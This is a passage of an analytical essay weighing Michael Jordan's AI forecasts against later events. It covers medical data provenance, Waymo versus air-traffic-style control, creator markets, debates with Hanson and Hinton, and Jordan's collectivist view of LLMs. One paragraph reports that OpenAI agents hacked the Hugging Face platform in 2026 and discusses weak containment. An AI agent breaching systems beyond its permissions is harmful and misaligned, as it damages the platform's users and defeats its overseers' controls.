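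Even if the British researchers had put an exact error bar on their 1 in 20 figure, the figure would still have been wrong for the new machine. The clinic needed provenance, meaning a record of which machine the number came from and a check on whether it still applied. Jordan made a back-of-the-envelope estimate that many thousands of people worldwide received the same diagnosis that day and that some babies died needlessly. Because the estimate is rough, the story is better evidence of how such an error happens than of how often it does.

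LLMs raise the same problem on a much larger scale. According to Schrepel, Jordan complains that nobody tracks how old or representative their data is. "Nobody" is too strong, but most developers disclose little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. Part of the fall may be because the index added new companies and questions. IBM scored 95, so companies that disclose little are largely choosing to.

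The EU's AI Act now requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The summary must list the main public datasets and the largest websites from which the company collected material. The Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

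These summaries describe a whole model, so a doctor can't use one to trace a particular answer to the data behind it and check whether that data fits the patient. Chatbots that search the web and link to what they find come closer to allowing this, at least for the parts of an answer that are based on those pages.

Good testing can make up for some of what is missing. In a randomized trial of mammography screening among about 106,000 women in Sweden (Gommers et al., 2026, The Lancet), radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

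The researchers could learn this without knowing what was in the AI system's training data, because they tested the system on the patients and equipment it was meant for. Jordan's clinic apparently made no such check when its new machine arrived. Even a good trial can go out of date, and a hospital with different scanners or patients would need at least a smaller check of its own.

The claim about provenance is *borne out*. The Swedish trial shows that hospitals can manage the problem, but they still need careful studies to do it, even with more capable models.

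### Self-driving cars and air-traffic control

Transport was one of Jordan's main examples of intelligent infrastructure. He wrote in the essay that a self-driving transport system would probably look more like air-traffic control than like today's loosely connected human drivers. Air-traffic controllers on the ground track all the aircraft in an area and instruct the pilots so that the aircraft stay a safe distance apart.

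Waymo, which gives more than half a million driverless rides a week in the United States, has mostly taken the other approach. Each car drives itself using its own cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and onboard computer. The company handles some tasks centrally, such as matching riders with cars and updating maps, and its staff can advise a car remotely in a confusing situation. But no controller coordinates the cars with the rest of the traffic.

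The safety record counts against the idea that self-driving cars need such a controller. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But that figure measures how safely each car drives. Jordan was also writing about how the whole system works, and a city with very safe robotaxis could still have terrible traffic jams.

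The problems on California's freeways concern the system as a whole. On 11 November 2026 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, so a count of injury crashes would not include these incidents.

They were failures to coordinate with road crews and police. A shared, up-to-date feed of road closures might have prevented some of them, which fits Jordan's view. But human drivers mostly deal with cones and patrol cars without one, so better driving software might have been enough. Unlike separate human drivers, a fleet's cars run the same software, so many of them can make the same mistake in the same place.

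It is too early to judge Jordan's air-traffic-control forecast, because he described a complete transport system and gave no date for it. Waymo has shown that cars can drive safely without central control, but the freeway ban suggests that they still need better ways to coordinate with other road users.

### Markets for music, literature and journalism

Jordan also wrote in 2018 that music, literature and journalism needed markets in which data analysis links producers and consumers. In such a market, a musician might use listening data to find towns where a concert would sell out.

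LLMs have made it harder for some producers to reach an audience. Search engines sent people to the websites that had the information, but a chatbot often answers the question itself. Jordan pointed out in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025) that the people who wrote the original material then lose visitors. Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views on Wikipedia had fallen about 8% in a year, and he attributed the fall to generative AI and social media. Schrepel reports Jordan's worry that AI summaries weaken people's incentive to write for Wikipedia. The fall in page views alone doesn't show how many contributors have stopped writing.

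AI companies have begun to pay some publishers and authors. News Corp's 2024 licensing deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement compensated authors and publishers for piracy and did not set a price for training.

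Jordan had a different kind of market in mind. A licensing deal pays a large publisher for a whole collection, and a settlement pays for past copying. Neither pays an author more when a chatbot's users benefit from a particular book. To do that, a company would need to know which works contributed to which answers, and it generally has no such record for what a model learned in training. Subscription platforms such as Substack do connect writers directly with readers, so these markets partly exist, but they don't pay writers whose work reaches people through a chatbot. Jordan's claim that these fields need better markets is *borne out*, and the need has become more pressing since he made it.

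## How have Jordan, his supporters and his critics judged the record?

People began judging Jordan's claims before LLMs existed. Their early replies show what other well-informed people expected at the time, but not how the claims turned out.

### Replies from 2015 to 2019

In a December 2015 column, which Nautilus reprinted, Manning agreed with Jordan that deep learning's results in language had been modest so far. Google had cut transcription errors in its voicemail service by 49% with a deep network, and nothing in higher-level language processing had improved that much. Manning thought this might well continue, because the biggest gains might be possible only when the input is a raw signal, such as sound. But he was "much less convinced" by Jordan's objection to the method. In deep learning, a researcher chooses a network design and a measure of error, and training adjusts the network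 to reduce that error. Manning called this approach "compelling and powerful".

So Manning judged the method better than Jordan did, but he was cautious about how far it would go. The optimists made mistakes too. In November 2014 Hinton said he would be disappointed if, in five years, no system could watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened. Systems that do this well arrived several years later than that. Still, planning around Hinton's forecast would have prepared someone better for LLMs than planning around Jordan's.

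In July 2019 the *Harvard Data Science Review* printed eleven comments alongside Jordan's essay. Jordan counted only two commentators as disagreeing with his framing, the finance economist Andrew Lo and the entrepreneur Brendan McCord. He did not count the Stanford researchers Candès, Duchi and Sabatti (2019), who replied in *Comments on Michael Jordan's Essay*. The computer scientist Barbara Grosz agreed that the field needed an engineering discipline whose systems "should be built to work as claimed". But in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's Article*, Grosz (2019) thought he had left out a historical lesson and a crucial part of the engineering challenge.

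The statistician David Donoho was harsher about the technology than Jordan. In his reply, also called *Comments on Michael Jordan's Essay*, Donoho (2019) argued that machines make new decisions by reusing records of what people did when faced with a task. He called this "recycled intelligence" and warned that it "may give systematically wrong answers", as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019). His example was a spellchecker, which is as likely to add errors as to remove them when the writer spells well.

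McCord had asked what could guide researchers if not the brain, since it is hard to imagine any other intelligence. Jordan answered with a story about Martians who look at Earth for ideas. They find the brain too complicated to copy, but they notice that nearly every restaurant in a city has the ingredients it needs, day after day. Many people make local decisions, each with a little of the information, and the market as a whole adapts without anyone planning for the whole city. Jordan thought this counted as intelligence by any reasonable definition.

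The story is a good answer to McCord because it describes another kind of intelligence that engineers can study. But it is little evidence of how soon machines would imitate human intelligence. Jordan's argument about timing relied on the brain being hard to understand, but LLM developers made their progress without understanding it.

### Hanson's rebuttal

Stephen José Hanson, a psychologist and brain-imaging researcher at Rutgers University, had known Jordan since graduate school. He titled his rebuttal of the essay *AI: Nope, the revolution is here and this time it is the real thing*. The two discussed it on video on 15 June 2021, and AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) provides the transcript.

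Hanson described a conference, probably in 2017, where Google researchers showed him remarkably good machine translation. He asked how they dealt with syntax and whether they worked with a linguist. They replied, "Not really." Jordan told Hanson, "I think this won't be very successful in the real-world." Hanson answered that it was already successful and that people used it in all sorts of situations.

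Hanson was right. Google had begun moving its public translation service to neural networks in 2016, so Jordan was wrong about the present as well as the future. Jordan may instead have meant that ignoring the past would fail, since Hanson had just complained that researchers were doing this. But when Hanson corrected him, Jordan didn't say so and began talking about which companies had the best business models.

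Jordan also called DeepMind's game-playing systems "a parlour trick" with beautiful mathematics underneath. He considered its work on protein folding a real contribution to knowledge, but he denied that it was AI, calling it optimization and biological knowledge "brought together in a good engineering way". That view fits the categories in his essay, since AlphaFold doesn't imitate a person. But it also makes his skepticism harder to test, because AI will always look disappointing if a success stops counting as AI once it proves useful.

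Hanson's own forecasts were not much better. In the same conversation, he said nobody would find a network with 70 trillion weights that suddenly becomes intelligent, and he raised the prospect of a third backlash against neural networks. But he saw more clearly than Jordan that the methods already worked and that their success needed explaining.

Hanson returned to this point with Hinton in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022). He recalled accusing Jordan of making "diminishing comments" that could help bring on an AI winter, and telling Jordan he was "like the only person who doesn't get this". Hinton replied that there was also Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of deep learning.

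Part of the disagreement was about statistics. Statisticians traditionally wanted a model to have fewer parameters than data points, because a model with too many can memorize its examples. Hinton pointed out that a very large network can memorize even random answers, yet the same network finds the real pattern when there is one. Hanson wondered why a statistician as good as Jordan wasn't more worried about this. Jordan had told Hanson in 2021 that he was less bothered by it than Hanson was. He was more interested in how such systems would interact with people, and in how to get the systems to grasp meaning when "really all they are doing" was mimicking humans.

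Hinton proposed translation as a test of understanding. In French, "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too big" needs a masculine pronoun, because "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase and the pronoun must be feminine. Grammar alone doesn't determine the pronoun, so a translator has to know that big things don't fit into small ones. Hinton said in 2022 that networks could handle only some of these sentences, and that once they could handle them it would be hard to say they didn't understand. Current models handle them routinely. This makes "mimicking" a much less informative description than it was in 2021, though it doesn't settle what understanding is.

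Jordan's interview with the engineering body IEEE was published in 2021, after GPT-3 and in the same year as his debate with Hanson. Pretz (2021), in *Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says*, reported his view that AI was "nowhere near" able to replace people in many tasks involving reasoning, real-world knowledge and social interaction. The Institute (2021), IEEE's member magazine, quoted his complaint that people talked as if there were "some kind of intelligent thought in computers". "We don't have that," he said. This was a mostly fair description of 2021, when GPT-3 still made mistakes in simple arithmetic, but poor guidance about the next few years, because reasoning models arrived in 2024.

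### What Jordan changed and what he kept

In his 2025 paper on a "collectivist" view of AI, published two years after GPT-4 came out, Jordan grants that LLMs produce "(strikingly) fluent language" and form useful abstractions from what people have written. He explains their success as familiar machine learning with one key novelty, "that the data was human language, in truly massive quantities". He had doubted a similar combination in 2014, but he doesn't mention that doubt in the paper, and no source was found in which he revisits it.

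In the paper, Jordan disputes that an LLM is best understood as one humanlike mind. Someone using an LLM is dealing indirectly with the vast number of people who wrote its training text, so he thinks it is just as valid to compare the model to a culture. He prefers to compare AI systems as a whole to a market, in which people are both producers and consumers.

He uses mice to show why the group matters. Suppose a maze has food on the left twice as often as on the right. A mouse on its own does best by always going left, which finds food two-thirds of the time. Real mice go left only two-thirds of the time, which lowers each one's success to (2/3)² + (1/3)², or five-ninths. But if every mouse always went left, none would eat the food on the right.

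The comparison with a culture explains why LLMs know so much, and it resembles Donoho's idea of recycled intelligence. It explains less well what reinforcement learning adds, because this training can find solutions that nobody wrote down. DeepMind's AlphaGo found strong moves in the board game Go that surprised expert players. Human experts also build on a culture and go beyond it, so Jordan can say that this is how intelligence works. But then the comparison doesn't distinguish LLMs from people or give a reason to expect less of LLMs.

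His argument about hidden information is stronger. Suppose a store tests products before selling them, and 5% of bad products pass. A supplier pays $10,000 for each test, and a pass is worth $100,000. A bad product brings in $5,000 on average, so it isn't worth the fee. If a pass is worth $1 million, the average rises to $50,000, and suppliers will submit as many bad products as they can. The test is just as accurate, but the store now has to charge at least $50,000 to keep bad products out.

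Jordan and his co-authors proved a general form of this rule. Such a contract deters bad products exactly when a supplier with a bad product would get back, on average, no more than a dollar for each dollar staked. Statisticians call a payoff that meets this condition an e-value. More data about past products won't remove the problem, because the supplier profits from hiding what it knows. But a better test would help. If only 0.5% of bad products passed, the original fee would be enough even for the $1 million prize. More capable AI could provide such a test, so capability matters more here than Jordan's emphasis on economics suggests.

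Jordan was blunter in October 2026, when Arthur Cerf interviewed him for the French newspaper Libération. *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) quotes him as calling superintelligence "a science-fiction term", though not an absurd one. In Jordan's summary, Hinton argues for it by saying that scientists have worked out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon, that they can copy the result as often as they like, and that the copies will pool what they learn and improve exponentially. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," Jordan said.

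That goes too far. The copying step is routine, since companies already run many copies of the same model. The first step doesn't fairly describe what Hinton told Hanson in 2022, which was that the brain probably does not use backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. The argument doesn't need that step, because a machine could improve itself without working like a brain. Jordan's doubt about exponential growth is more reasonable. AI is already speeding up AI research, but nobody knows how long that can continue.

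Cerf also asked him about an incident that summer in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jordan blamed bad engineering and said that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. Engineers do cause explosions and crashes on purpose, but they contain them, so his comparison works best as a complaint about containment. Bad engineering also can't be the whole explanation, because a weaker system under the same poor controls could not have hacked the platform.

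He also made a new prediction in the interview. He was "almost certain" that companies would realize they could download Chinese open-weight models and run them themselves, and that the market would then move away from OpenAI and Anthropic. He said the two companies could collapse. As with his big-data winter, he was predicting that customers would stop paying, but this time he gave no date.

On the podcast in November, according to Schrepel, Jordan rejected the idea of a single model "sitting on a hill knowing everything". People keep much of what they know local, for privacy or competitive advantage, and would do so however capable the model became. This argument counts against one central model but not against capable models in general, because a company can run a capable model on its own private files.

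### Supporters and critics since GPT-3

Cerf gives Jordan the clearest credit for foresight: "In a way, he had warned us." The warning was that the term "artificial intelligence" would cause confusion, and Jordan says he wasn't the only one to give it. The credit is fair, since he complained in 2018 that people were lumping everything into AI, but it doesn't extend to his doubts about what machines could do. Cerf and Schrepel also recall that in 2016 *Science* called him the most influential computer scientist, but that measured his influence on research, not the accuracy of his forecasts.

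Other supporters share Jordan's outlook but have not judged his record. Divya Siddarth, Daron Acemoglu, Danielle Allen and colleagues, including Jordan, published *How AI Fails Us* in 2021. They criticized the pursuit of autonomous machines that compete with people and concentrate power in a few companies, and they wanted a variety of technologies that help people cooperate. Jordan's co-authors supported his priorities, but they wrote before ChatGPT and could not assess how his claims would hold up after its release.

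Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and colleagues made a related argument in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025). They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. This supports Jordan's view of what an LLM is, but the support is only partly independent, because the sociologist James Evans co-wrote both this article and *How AI Fails Us*. A person could also accept the whole argument and still think Jordan badly underestimated these models.

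The only critical assessment of Jordan's record found from the period since GPT-3 is Hanson's, which predates GPT-4. For general comparison, Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scores 18 months of AI forecasts, though not Jordan's. Professional-level forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Underestimating progress was therefore common, even among people who made their forecasts long after Jordan and had already seen LLMs.

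### Was the essay a forecast?

A critic can say that Jordan misjudged the most important technical development in his field, and a defender can answer that his 2018 essay was about priorities. In it, Jordan asked whether human-imitative AI was the best or only way to reach the larger goals. He replied first, in the excerpt that Digital Scholarship reprints, that success had been limited and "we are very far from realizing human-imitative AI aspirations". His second point, which he called more important, was that success in human-imitative AI was neither sufficient nor necessary for IA and II.

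The defense explains why much of the essay has held up. Making models far more capable has not given hospitals a record of where their numbers came from, or led to authors being paid when their books shape a chatbot's answers. In his 2019 reply, Jordan also called human-imitative AI a grand and worthy aim, so he wasn't telling everyone to abandon it.

But the first point is still a claim about capability, and Jordan used it to argue against waiting for progress in human-imitative AI. A defender also can't entirely separate his priorities from his forecast, because how much effort a line of research deserves depends partly on how soon it will work and how much it will help with everything else. Antibiotics are neither sufficient nor necessary for recovering from an infection, since some patients die with them and others recover without them, but they were still well worth developing. Jordan's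 claim that human-imitative AI is neither sufficient nor necessary therefore doesn't show that the field should have given it less attention.

The critic's case is also incomplete, because it explains why LLMs would have surprised Jordan's readers but not why the problems he listed remain. To show that his priorities were wrong, a critic would have to show that general models are solving those problems faster than direct work would have. Progress in software and mathematics makes this plausible for some of the problems, but there is little evidence either way for markets and medical records.

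Jordan's own best example of direct work is United Masters, a company that connects musicians with listeners and brands. When a brand uses a song, the musician gets paid. Jordan reports that the company has signed more than 1.5 million musicians, and that the NBA and Bose have used their music. He advised on the company's design and sits on its board. The number of musicians signed doesn't show how much they earn, but United Masters does show that someone can build the kind of market he described without a humanlike machine.
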